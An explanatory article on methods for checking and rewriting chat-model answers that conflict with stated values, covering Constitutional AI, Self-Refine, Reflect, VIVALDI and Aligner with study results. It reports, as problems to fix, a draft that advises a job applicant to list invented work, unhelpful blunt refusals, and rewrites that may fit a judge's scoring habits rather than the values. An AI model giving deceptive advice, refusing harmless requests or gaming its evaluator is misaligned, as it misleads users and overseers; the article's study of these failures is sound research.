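# Rewriting AI answers that conflict with stated values: methods, number of candidates and reliability

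## What happens when a draft answer conflicts with stated values

Modern chat assistants run on language models, which are programs that write text piece by piece. Whoever runs an assistant usually has rules for its answers, such as avoiding stereotypes, referring medical questions to a doctor, and being honest. These rules are the assistant's stated values, and a written list of them is called a constitution. Models sometimes break these rules. One remedy is to retrain the model. Another, the subject here, is to check each draft answer against the stated values before the user sees it, and replace it if the two conflict.

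Suppose a job applicant asks how to explain a fourteen-month gap in a CV. The model's first answer, the draft, is mostly good, advising her to open with her skills, list her jobs in reverse order and keep the wording brief and unapologetic. But for the gap itself, it suggests listing a freelance consulting job she never had, since few employers would check. This conflicts with the stated value of honesty, which the operator has spelled out as a rule against advising anyone to deceive.

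### From draft to replacement

Once the answer is drafted, a judge checks it against the stated values. The judge may be a second model, a classifier or the drafting model under a new prompt. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model rate its own draft from 1 to 5 on every principle and rewrite it if any rating is below 3. Under this rule, the CV draft would be rewritten if it failed on one principle, even though it would do well on friendliness, clarity and most other things an operator might list. A later method from the same group, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops the ratings. The model instead notes briefly which principles a revision could serve better, then outputs KEEP or REVISE.

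A low score gives the rewriter, the model that revises the draft, very little information about what to change, so the next step is to diagnose the problem. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) contains a simple template for this. A critic model receives one principle and the answer, and returns a rationale with a short list of required changes. A second template then instructs the rewriter to use only that critique. For the CV draft, the list would contain only the invented job. Restricting the rewriter to the critique seems wise, because a model told only to make an answer more honest may well change the advice on tone too.

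Not all systems check a rewritten answer before returning it. *Reflect* revises an answer that gets a low rating and returns the revision without a second check. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) proposes a repair system called VIVALDI, whose simplest version scores the rewritten answer and keeps the earlier one if the rewrite matches the target values less closely.

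A candidate that passes replaces the draft. If none passes, the system must show the draft anyway, refuse to answer, or hand the case to a person. Showing the draft is reasonable when the judge found only a minor conflict, but in the CV case it would send the applicant the same advice that the first check flagged.

### Why a model breaks a value it endorses

Rewriting is needed because a model may endorse honesty, meaning only that it outputs agreement when asked about the value, and still give dishonest advice. Psychologists have long used the term "value-action gap" for the same mismatch in people, who may profess a value and then act against it. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences from those revealed by choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

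Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured how often the choices of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, contradicted their stated values. They asked each model how far it agreed with 56 values in 132 settings (12 countries and 11 topics). Separately, they had it choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. Depending on the model, choice and statement contradicted each other in 14 to 19% of the 7,392 cases. Some of these contradictions seem weak. In one, a model disagreed with "social power" as a value in an Indian workplace, then picked the action of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates, and holds everyone to deadlines, which many people who dislike domination would also do.

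The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow, so a percentage from a forced choice partly reflects the question format. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which 24 models ranked 16 values with the order implied by their choices in dilemmas. The two orders matched much better when the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" while stating their values. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

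The gap persists in free-written advice, which is closer to the applicant's case. Rakshit and her co-authors collected 4,941 requests for advice. For each one, a model first stated which of ten broad values the advice should encourage or discourage, and then wrote the advice. GPT-4o's advice matched its stated values with a score of 0.45, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30. Having the model reason step by step first lowered its score to 0.42. Two of the three other models also got worse with reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash got slightly better. GPT-4o's answers often left out values that had appeared in its reasoning. This happened with security in 1,386 of 4,393 cases and with power in 872 of 1,050.

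Part of the gap between stated values and advice may come from how the study scores benevolence. Its judge counts an answer as benevolent only when the advice puts the welfare of a particular close person first, so an answer can be kind throughout and get no credit. When asked, GPT-4o had favoured benevolence in 82% of the scenarios. The gap is probably real, but the estimate of its exact size is unreliable.

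Some of the explanation lies in how models write. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) sets out the standard formula. With a request x, a principle c and an answer made of the words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x, c) = P(y₁ | x, c) × P(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next word given the request, the principle and the words already written. The principle has some influence on every word, but no factor scores the finished answer against it. Once the CV draft has reached "for that period you could list", a fluent continuation is easy to find, and a false one is as fluent as a true one.

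A model judging a draft can see the complete answer, which it can't do while writing it. *Reflect*, by Bell and colleagues, reports that models trained to follow instructions are better at identifying violations than at avoiding them, and suggests this as the likely reason. Self-correction depends heavily on that difference. If a model were no better at spotting the invented job than at leaving it out, having it check its own work would help little. Other researchers have questioned self-correction, mostly on mathematical and factual questions.

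Stating the values more forcefully before the model starts writing would take less computation than repairing drafts afterward. Mahajan's group tried a version of this approach by putting each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a request, and repeating the dilemmas. A few small models became more consistent, but many models became less so, including every Claude model the group tried. Sixteen ranked values are a lot to apply at once, and the group cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which the same method improved alignment by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six. A single rule about honesty might work better, but some drafts would still need repair.

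### Four answers to the applicant

The smallest change the system can make is to delete the sentence about the freelance job. This keeps all the sound advice and leaves almost no room for new mistakes. But the applicant asked how to explain the gap, and only the deleted sentence gave her anything to write there, so her CV would be well organised but the gap would remain unexplained.

The rewriter could instead replace the sentence with truthful advice. It could tell the applicant to list any paid work, volunteering or study from those months with its real dates or, if there was none, to write "career break" and add a short reason if she is comfortable giving one. This keeps the rest of the draft and still accounts for the gap, losing only the appearance of an unbroken record. Because the rewriter does not have the applicant's history, it has to make the advice conditional or ask her. "List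 the freelance work you did" sounds honest, but it assumes she did freelance work when she may not have.

Writing a new answer from scratch gives the rewriter the most freedom. The new answer might address both the cover letter and the interview, and it might be better than the draft. But it loses the draft's advice on structure and tone unless the rewriter happens to produce it again, and because every sentence is new, any of them could break some other principle.

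The model can also refuse. Saying "I can't help with misleading an employer" satisfies the honesty rule but achieves nothing else. It is also unfair to the applicant, who asked for nothing dishonest; the fault was in the draft. *Reflect-Reasoning*, by Bell and colleagues, separates blunt refusals, which offer neither a reason nor an alternative, from refusals that rest on a stated principle. Blunt refusals made up 7.5% of refusals by their trained models, compared with 18.1% for the untrained models with the same principles in the system prompt. A refusal that declines to invent a job and then shows how to word a career break is nearly the same as the truthful edit.

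### Three tests of a replacement

A replacement can be judged on whether it agrees with the stated values, whether it preserves the draft's correct and useful content, and whether it is helpful, meaning that it serves the user's request. The CV case shows why it is a mistake to treat these as one quality, as people tend to do when they call a replacement "better".

A bare refusal agrees with the values but neither helps the applicant nor preserves the draft. A good new answer agrees with the values and helps her, but keeps almost nothing from the draft. Deleting the conflicting part keeps everything worth keeping but still doesn't give her enough help. An edit that changes "invent a freelance job" to "describe the period as consulting" would keep nearly every word of the draft but would still advise her to lie.

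How much of the draft remains hardly matters for a CV, as long as the replacement is honest and helpful. It matters more when the draft contains things that the rewriter could not have worked out, such as a long calculation by a stronger model, or when nobody has a reliable way to measure helpfulness. Keeping more of the draft is then safer because it limits the damage a rewrite can do.

Evaluations often run only some of these tests. Human raters compared VIVALDI's rewrites with the original answers and picked the one that showed the stated values better, so a rewrite that dropped half the practical advice could still be chosen. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to correct other models' answers, and they scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately. On one set of harmful questions, their mid-sized corrector made Llama 2 70B's answers 4.1% more harmless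 and 6.6% less helpful. Neither figure measures how much of the original answers the corrector kept.

### History

Critique and revision against written principles began in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. A model revised its own answers one principle at a time, and the revisions became training data, so users saw only the retrained model's answers. In 2023, Self-Refine applied critique and revision at the time of answering, for tasks such as mathematics and dialogue, but without a constitution. In 2024, Ji and colleagues introduced a separate correction model whose standard for a good answer was fixed during training. Since 2025, much of the work has turned to values that the operator supplies with the question. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* fits this trend only partly, because it shifts word probabilities while the model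 writes instead of revising a draft. Two 2026 methods from Bell's group do revise drafts. *Reflect* drafts, rates and revises by prompting alone, while *Reflect-Reasoning* trains models in a similar routine without tying them to fixed principles. On principles absent from training, an independent judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of the prompted routine in 67 to 87% of comparisons, depending on the model.

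## Rewriting by prompt: critique, repair plan and revision

The easiest rewriter to set up is an ordinary chat model with new instructions. It needs no training on corrected answers, so an operator who changes the stated values only has to edit the prompts. How well this works depends on the instructions in the prompts, and researchers have tried quite different wordings and procedures since 2022.

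### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a pair of prompts similar to those in later methods. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. They first ask the model to critique its answer by identifying how it is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes that the hack invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. They then ask for a revision without any such content, and the new answer advises against the hack and mentions the legal risk.

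The revised answer can go through the same two prompts again. The group ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 requests and drew one of sixteen principles at random for each round. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the group added worked examples of both to the prompt.

Drawing principles at random suited the group's purpose of producing varied revisions for training data, but it is much less suitable for repairing a single answer. With four independent draws from sixteen principles, any given principle is drawn for only about 23% of answers. Many of the sixteen overlap, which reduces the problem, but an operator with only one rule about honesty will want the model to apply it every time.

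The group scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, while the helpfulness score fell. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and the effect of later ones was harder to see. They warn that preference models grow less reliable at high scores. The later revisions had the highest harmlessness scores, so the steady rise may overstate how much they improved.

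Some loss of helpfulness was inevitable because these users asked for harmful things, and in a narrow sense an answer that explains the wifi hack helps them more than one that advises against it. The CV applicant asked for nothing harmful, so her answer need not become less helpful. But the revision request in the wifi example only covers what to remove, so following such a request for four rounds does little to protect the useful parts of the draft.

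Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. With small models, these revisions scored lower on harmlessness. With large models, revisions made after a critique always scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to matter. Even the largest model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. The group kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That seems a weak reason, since a wrong critique that barely affects the revision does little to explain it.

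### When the critique matters

In other work the critique made a large difference. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model with three prompts, one each for drafting, feedback and refining, and repeated the last two steps up to four times. Write M for the model, x for the request, yₜ for the answer after t rounds and fₜ for the feedback on that answer. The next answer is then

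yₜ₊₁ = M(refining prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Each new attempt is therefore written with all earlier attempts and their feedback in the prompt, which should help the model avoid repeating a mistake. The prompts call for feedback that is specific, pointing to the phrase at fault, and actionable, proposing a change likely to help. For example, telling a programmer to stop repeating a calculation inside a loop is specific and actionable, unlike telling her to make the code faster.

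When asked to turn a positive review into a negative one or the reverse, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. Feedback made much less difference when the task was to speed up code, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

These results are compatible with those from *Constitutional AI* if a critique helps mainly when the revision prompt does not already identify the fault. The wifi revision request listed the kinds of content to remove, so a large model could find them without a critique. A bare request to improve a text does not specify what would count as an improvement. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is correct, an operator with one principle can probably include that principle in the revision prompt and skip the critique, but an operator with twenty needs a step that identifies which ones the draft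 breaks.

A critique also has to find the fault. On mathematics, Self-Refine gained at most 0.2 percentage points with any of the three main models, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. Conflicts with stated values are often easier to spot than calculation errors. The invented consulting job is of intermediate difficulty, because the sentence looks like normal CV advice until the judge notices that the applicant never mentioned consulting.

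### Reflect: rate first, then revise

*Reflect*, the prompting method from Bell and colleagues, uses the whole constitution in every step, whereas Madaan's group used none. The model writes its draft with all the principles in the system prompt, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each of them. If no rating is below 3, the process stops there. This saves computation and protects good answers, which an unnecessary revision can make worse.

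If any principle gets a 1 or a 2, the model receives one more prompt, which marks the failing principles. The model is told to describe the draft's strengths and weaknesses, explain the low ratings, suggest concrete improvements, and then write a revised answer that makes those improvements without over-correcting. It writes the critique and then the revision in one pass. Each word depends on the words before it, so the critique can influence the revision. If the revision came first, the critique could only justify it.

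One of the group's sample conversations shows how the procedure works and one of its weaknesses. A parent wants to motivate a child to do chores and has settled on a chart with a weekly allowance. The constitution for this test has ten principles, one of which is to mention major events from US history. Mistral 7B, a small open model, drafts a sensible checklist, then rates it 1 for history and 3 or more for everything else. In its revision, it adds the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad to the advice on chores, but drops a short paragraph saying that every child is different and the parent may want to experiment. The model had cited that paragraph when it rated the draft 3 on two other principles. The revision therefore addressed one principle by removing support for two others, and because *Reflect* ran for only one cycle, there was no later step to catch the loss.

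Bell's group wanted values that the models had not learned in training, so it wrote a second constitution of twelve unusual principles. Answers were supposed to include, among other things, gentle humour, a postcolonial critique, a historical parallel from outside the West and the consequences for seven generations. The group tested each constitution with three models on 500 prompts, most of them written to provoke bad answers. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, then rated every answer on every principle, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. Its verdicts on violations agreed with those of human raters in 81 to 89% of cases.

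| Constitution | Model | Violation rate of drafts | Violation rate after *Reflect* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

All six reductions are larger than chance would explain. They are also gains over ordinary prompting, because the models that wrote the drafts already had the principles in their prompts. On the twelve principles, GPT-4.1-mini's violations fell by more than half, but its average rating rose only from 4.55 to 4.65. The average reflects little of this improvement because most answers were already acceptable.

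Claude's 47.3% is less alarming than it sounds because a violation here is usually an omission. Nearly all the twelve principles require the model to include something, so an answer without a joke or a Buddhist idea can count as a violation, just as a harmful answer can. A rewriter can repair an omission by adding a sentence, but the CV draft contains a sentence that should be removed. The list of ten principles is more relevant to that case because it includes things to avoid, such as assumptions about the user's state of mind, as well as things to include. GPT-4.1-mini did very well on this list, but its score is an average over all ten principles and doesn't separate the two kinds. Bell's group also suspects that the judge favours answers that mention the principles explicitly. If so, some of the improvement comes from naming the principles rather than following them better.

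Small models may gain the most from revision. The smallest GPT-4.1 model's average score on the twelve principles rose from 4.10 to 4.61, slightly above the score of the next larger model's drafts. The largest model's average rose only from 4.85 to 4.93.

The rewriter's earlier training limits what the prompts can achieve. When the researchers replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a three-principle constitution, the answers became more combative but still did not comply with the truly harmful requests, and the model refused 12% of them outright. This is good for most operators, but it also means that a rewriter may fail to follow a legitimate principle that conflicts with its training.

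The test offers little evidence on helpfulness. When the constitution was honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge rated the revised answers 4.80 out of 5 for helpfulness, but Bell's group reports no helpfulness rating for the drafts. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. The revision probably didn't serve the parent with the chore chart better than the draft did.

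### What extra tokens buy

The group measured the computation used for rating and revising in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For comparison, it adapted Self-Refine to use a constitution. Self-Refine's original prompts were not enough, because the model's feedback drifted towards values it had learned in training, such as being helpful and harmless. The adapted version writes a critique, scores every principle from 0 to 3, revises, and can repeat the cycle until it finds no further need for revision. The group ran both methods with GPT-4.1-mini on the twelve unusual principles and on honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed.

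| Method | Tokens, 12 principles | Violation rate, 12 principles | Tokens, 3 principles | Violation rate, 3 principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
| *Reflect* | 3,717 | 3.5% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.8% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, until it stops | 20,744 | 1.4% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

On the twelve principles, *Reflect* left almost twice as many violations as one cycle of the adapted Self-Refine. Of 6,000 verdicts on 500 prompts, 207 were violations after *Reflect* and about 110 after Self-Refine. Bell and colleagues call the two rates comparable, which understates the difference. If each violation is expensive for an operator, the lower rate might well justify using twice as many tokens.

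Further cycles are much less worthwhile. *Reflect* used roughly 3,000 extra tokens per answer and removed about half a violation, or some 5,800 tokens for each violation removed. The later cycles of the adapted Self-Refine used some 13,500 extra tokens per answer and removed about one violation for every nineteen answers, or around 256,000 tokens for each violation removed.

On the three familiar principles, there were too few violations to conclude that the adapted Self-Refine did harm, although the violation rate more than doubled after one cycle. If there were 500 prompts here too, which fits the percentages exactly, there were 1,500 verdicts. The drafts then had 4 violations, *Reflect* left 3, one cycle of the adapted Self-Refine left 9 and the full procedure left 8. If 13 violations fell at random between the drafts and the one-cycle revisions, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 9 would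 occur about 27% of the time. The evidence that *Reflect* did any good is equally weak, since it left only one violation fewer than the drafts had.

The risk is still worth taking seriously because the scoring prompt in the adapted version tells the model to be rigorous and warns that most good answers will get only 6 or 7 points out of 9. With that instruction, a model will criticise something in nearly any draft, including those that need no change. *Reflect* is less prone to this because it leaves a draft alone unless some rating falls below 3, but its ratings also flag violations where the stronger judge finds none. Because drafts break a principle in fewer than 3 verdicts per 1,000, even a small rate of false alarms would mean that most revisions are made to acceptable answers.

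### VIVALDI: a repair plan for ten values

VIVALDI, the repair system from Rakshit and colleagues, compares the values an answer expresses with the values it should express, and bases its repair instructions on that comparison rather than on a prose critique, which can be vague or wrong. In the version that repairs finished answers, the target is the model's own statement about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, which include security, achievement, benevolence and power. Each value is labelled +1 to encourage it, −1 to discourage it or 0 for neither.

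GPT-4.1-mini first lists the values that serve as reasons in the draft, and the larger GPT-4.1 labels each of them. Under the instructions, a value counts as present only if the recommendation would change without it. An audit then compares the labels with the target. The system must add any missing value, soften or remove any value that the draft expresses although the target is neutral, and flip any value that the draft encourages when it should discourage it, or the reverse.

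A planner, again GPT-4.1-mini, turns these findings into a plain-language repair plan. If the value of security is missing, the plan might call for a concrete reason about reducing risk. The plan must change the recommendation itself, because adding a few words about safety would not be enough to pass the extractor. The finished answer must not name the values. GPT-4o then rewrites the answer according to the plan.

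Acceptance depends on a simple count. The system labels the new answer and calculates

match = (number of values whose label equals the target) ÷ 10

The method accepts the new answer if the new answer's match is at least as high as the current one's. Otherwise it keeps the current answer and stops. Computer scientists call this rule greedy because it compares each new candidate only with the best so far. The rule ensures that the match never falls, at least as measured by the extractor.

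The count gives all ten values equal weight. Suppose a draft matches the target on six values. A rewrite that fixes achievement but loses the match on security also matches on six, so it replaces the draft. A rewrite that fixes two minor values but loses the match on an important one matches on seven and counts as progress. An operator who cares much more about one value than the others would need to weight the count or reject any rewrite that doesn't match on that value.

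For the final evaluation, Rakshit's group used a stricter measure, the alignment rate. Each of the three labels gets its own score. Precision, P, is the share of the answers' uses of that label that agree with the target, and recall, R, is the share of the target's uses that the answers reproduce. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

and the alignment rate is the average of the three F1 scores. Since each label counts equally, a system that expressed no values at all could not score well merely because many targets are neutral.

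On 500 requests for advice, GPT-4o's drafts had an alignment rate of 0.451. The rate rose to 0.539 after one rewrite and 0.577 after up to two. If changing a label from "encourage" to "neutral" counts as one step, the drafts were about 3.4 steps from the target in total across all ten values. That distance fell to 2.5 steps after one rewrite and 2.2 after up to two. The answers were especially hard to align on power, one of the ten values.

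The researchers also tried repairing the model's reasoning before it wrote the answer, but this gained almost nothing. For answers written after step-by-step reasoning, the rate was 0.432 without repair, 0.431 after one repair of the reasoning and 0.444 after two. When the system could also rewrite the answer, the rate rose to 0.533 with at most one repair and 0.521 with at most two. GPT-4o's answers often omit values that its reasoning included, so it makes sense that repairing only the reasoning achieved so little.

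The judge that scored these answers used the same extraction prompts that guided the repairs. Rakshit's group accepts that some of the gain may come from fitting the judge instead of the values, and therefore showed people unlabeled pairs of answers from 60 scenarios. Excluding ties, people chose the answer with one rewrite over the draft in 68.0% of comparisons, and the answer with up to two rewrites over the draft in 65.2%.

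Each figure comes from at most 60 comparisons, so chance could move it by about 12 points in either direction. The preference for rewritten answers over drafts is probably real, but the difference between 68.0% and 65.2% is well within that margin. People never compared the two rewrites directly, so the only evidence that the second improved on the first comes from the judge that guided it. Repairing only the reasoning won 56.7% of comparisons with one repair and 60.0% with two, neither clearly better than chance.

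Neither the main results nor the appendices measure helpfulness, which the rewriting may reduce. GPT-4o's stated targets are to encourage self-direction, benevolence and security in more than 80% of scenarios each, and to discourage power in 49%. When the draft lacks a value it should encourage, the plan is to add that value as a reason for the recommendation, even if it has little to do with the question. The judge credits benevolence only when the welfare of someone close is central, so a person who asks about a CV could get advice about her family, and this would raise the alignment rate.

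VIVALDI also needs more separate steps than *Reflect*. One round takes about six model calls: two to label the draft, one to plan repairs, one to rewrite and two to label the result. The planned repairs are easier to inspect than a prose critique, which may justify the extra calls where someone has to audit the changes. For an operator with a short list of rules, *Reflect*'s single prompt for critique and revision seems the better starting point.

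### How many revision rounds

Scores tend to rise with further rounds, but by smaller amounts. Madaan and colleagues followed three tasks over three rounds. The score for making code faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then only to 28.8 over the next two. The score for reversing the sentiment of a review rose slowly, from 33.9 to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8, with a slightly larger gain in the second round than in the first. The score for writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts improved most, from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7.

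Extra rounds are worthwhile in that last task because the sentence can lack many required concepts at once, the model can check which are absent, and each round can add a few more. A constitution with a dozen requirements is similar, which may be why the adapted Self-Refine kept finding violations to remove on the twelve principles. If a draft has only one false sentence, one round should be enough to remove it. If that round fails, a clearer critique is a better remedy than another round.

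More rounds can also undo earlier gains. When Madaan's group had the model invent acronyms, one quality sometimes improved while another declined, so the last version was not always the best. The group therefore scored each quality separately and used the scores to choose among the versions. Helpfulness scores in *Constitutional AI* also fell with more rounds, although the harmful requests account for part of that fall.

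Bell and colleagues found that one round often improved answers meaningfully with constitutions of five to twelve principles, and they used one round in all their *Reflect* experiments. Their algorithm also lets the model rate the revision and continue only while some principle scores below the threshold. They did not test this option, but it looks like the most sensible policy on the available evidence. The first round brings most of the measured benefit in nearly every case. In VIVALDI, the first round raised the alignment rate by 0.088 and the second by 0.038. A fixed second round would use tokens on answers that are already acceptable and expose them to new mistakes. Running it only when a conflict remains would avoid most of that.

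A high score after several rounds can also mislead, because each round gives the rewriter another chance to adapt to the judge's scoring habits. Choosing among several independent candidates has a similar risk, but errors in one candidate don't carry over to the next.

### One round on the CV draft

If honesty is one of several principles, the rating step should give the CV draft a 1 for honesty and a 4 or 5 for each of the others. The critique is then only about the invented consulting job.

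The wording of the next prompt matters a great deal. A *Constitutional AI*-style request to remove all dishonest content can lead the model to delete the sentence and leave the gap unexplained. A critique of the kind Madaan's group recommends would identify the sentence about consulting, explain that it tells the applicant to claim work she has not mentioned doing, and ask for a truthful way to account for those months. It should also state that the advice on skills, order and tone is sound and must stay. A capable model can make the truthful edit from this critique in one attempt.

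The published version of VIVALDI might miss the problem. Honesty is not one of its ten values, and an invented job fits one of them, achievement, well. The audit could fail to flag the false sentence but still recommend more benevolence. An operator would have to add honesty to the list before the repair plan could address the problem.

After the revision, the judge should rate honesty again. If the new answer still fails, a second round is justified, with the failed attempt and its critique in the prompt. If it passes, the system should show it to the applicant. If asked to improve it further, the rewriter would have no conflict to fix and might change the advice about brevity, which was fine in the draft.

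## Models trained to correct answers

A prompted rewriter is limited to the critique and revision skills it already has. Training can improve those skills, and can teach them to a model much smaller than the one that wrote the draft, but someone must first collect corrected answers or design a reward.

### Aligner: learning from corrected answers

To train Aligner, a separate correction model, Ji and colleagues gathered about 27,000 requests and had open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revised the answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, but left an answer unchanged if it already met that standard. The annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections. Each training example consists of the request x, the original answer d and the corrected answer d′.

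Training makes the corrected answers as probable as possible under the corrector, μ. It minimises the average over all triples of

−log μ(d′ | x, d)

This is ordinary supervised training with the draft added to the input. The formula does not include the drafting model, so an operator can train a corrector without access to that model's weights, then use it on answers from a commercial service.

A short argument connects this objective to the whole system. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the drafting model writes the draft y. The system can arrive at d′ from any draft, so the total probability of d′ is a sum over drafts, which is at least as large as any one of its terms:

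π′(d′ | x) = Σ μ(d′ | x, y) π(y | x) ≥ μ(d′ | x, d) π(d | x)

Taking negative logarithms gives

−log π′(d′ | x) ≤ −log μ(d′ | x, d) − log π(d | x)

The left side is the loss of the whole system. Only the first term on the right depends on the corrector, so training lowers an upper bound on the system's loss. The bound is very loose because a model could word its draft in countless ways, so any particular wording has a tiny probability and the last term is large. The bound shows that the objective is sensible, but it does not guarantee good corrections.

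Before training the model on corrections, the researchers trained it on triples whose third part repeated the second, to teach it to copy. They tried this warm-up with 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the data. It improved the final corrector, but they found no easy way to choose the right amount.

The warm-up suggests why correcting may be easier to learn than answering. A model that can copy already predicts the unchanged words of d′ with near certainty. Those words add little to the loss, so the model learns mostly from the places where d and d′ differ. In the CV case, the corrector would need to detect the invented job and replace it with the right kind of advice, but it would not need to be able to write a good CV. Ji and colleagues compare this to residual networks, image-recognition models in which each block of layers adds a change to its input instead of computing everything from scratch.

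The explanation is less convincing when the correction has little in common with the draft. If a harmful answer has to become a warning, the corrector can copy almost nothing and must write a new answer.

The researchers also found a pattern in the corrector's internal activity that controls how much it edits. Strengthening the pattern made the output differ more from the draft, almost linearly, and weakening it made the output closer to a copy of the draft. The corrector therefore seems to have learned to make corrections of different sizes, which is useful when most drafts need only a small change.

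### What Aligner improved

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and tested them on drafts from eleven models. Five of the eleven, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, had supplied no drafts for training. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with its draft, and the score was

(wins − losses) ÷ (wins + losses + ties)

A harmlessness score of 26% could mean 63 wins and 37 losses in 100 comparisons. It does not mean that the answers became 26% less harmful. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter corrector's scores for six of the models on two sets of harmful questions, first on BeaverTails and then on HarmfulQA.

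| Drafting model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average length before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6%, +16.3% | +25.8%, +28.0% | 80, 128 |
| Claude 2 | +58.4%, +69.4% | +30.3%, +42.1% | 26, 90 |
| Alpaca 7B | +34.9%, +38.2% | +47.0%, +70.7% | 67, 66 |
| Vicuna 33B | +51.0%, −1.0% | +55.9%, +33.6% | 109, 103 |
| Llama 2 7B | +19.9%, −5.7% | +7.4%, +22.1% | 269, 202 |
| Llama 2 70B | +5.2%, −6.6% | +2.4%, +4.1% | 286, 210 |

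Harmlessness improved for every model, and most for Alpaca, which had no safety training. The Llama 2 models already had a lot of safety training, so their answers needed less correction. Across all eleven models, the average harmlessness score was 23.8%.

The average for helpfulness was 21.9% on the harmful questions. The paper's summary gives 68.9%, which matches the average of two other tests, one of empathy towards people describing strong emotions and one of summarising conversations. The lower figure is the better guide for an operator who wants to repair conflicts with stated values, since adding sympathy to a curt reply is a different and probably easier task.

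The lengths have no stated unit, and the size of the corrector isn't given either. They must be in words or tokens, because 26 characters would hardly make a sentence. The corrector made very short answers longer and very long ones shorter, as one would expect if it had learned a typical length from its training data. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length and gained the most in helpfulness of the six. GPT-4 may have scored them higher for being longer, although a refusal of 26 words or tokens often does leave out something useful. Length can't explain every gain, because Alpaca's answers stayed the same length and still improved on both measures.

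The group also compared Aligner with prompted self-correction, using the prompts from *Constitutional AI* and a second self-critique method. It measured helpfulness and harmlessness for four drafting models, and Aligner had the highest score in six of the eight cases. Its advantage was largest for a weak model, a version of Alpaca built on Llama 2, where it scored 58.9% for harmlessness against 24.1% for the better prompted method. With GPT-4, Aligner did better on harmlessness (26.9% to 15.3%), but self-critique did better on helpfulness (26.6% to 17.5%). A separate corrector is probably most useful when the drafting model is poor at criticising itself, which is less often true of current models than of those from 2023.

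A small corrector also can't supply knowledge it lacks. The 7-billion-parameter version raised GPT-4's score on a mathematics test by only 0.11%, compared with 12.8% for Llama 2 7B. On questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, its score for GPT-4 was −1.2%. It could improve a much stronger model's answers to harmful requests because answering them well depends more on tone and judgement than on expertise. The CV case is similar, but correcting a wrong drug dose would be harder.

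Aligner learned fixed values, but prompts still have some influence on it. When the researchers told it to prioritize helpfulness, its corrections of GPT-4's answers beat its usual corrections by 21.7%. Telling it to prioritize harmlessness produced a gain of only 0.2%. It had already learned to improve both qualities, so the test provides little evidence about whether it could follow an unfamiliar rule, such as referring medical questions to a doctor.

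### Stream Aligner: one sentence at a time

Aligner cannot start until the draft is complete, so the user has to wait. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay by correcting each sentence as it appears. After the drafting model writes a sentence, the corrector reads the request, the text accepted so far and the new sentence, then copies or rewrites the new sentence. The result is added to the accepted text, and the drafting model continues. Each training example contains the request, the accepted text, the original next sentence and the corrected one.

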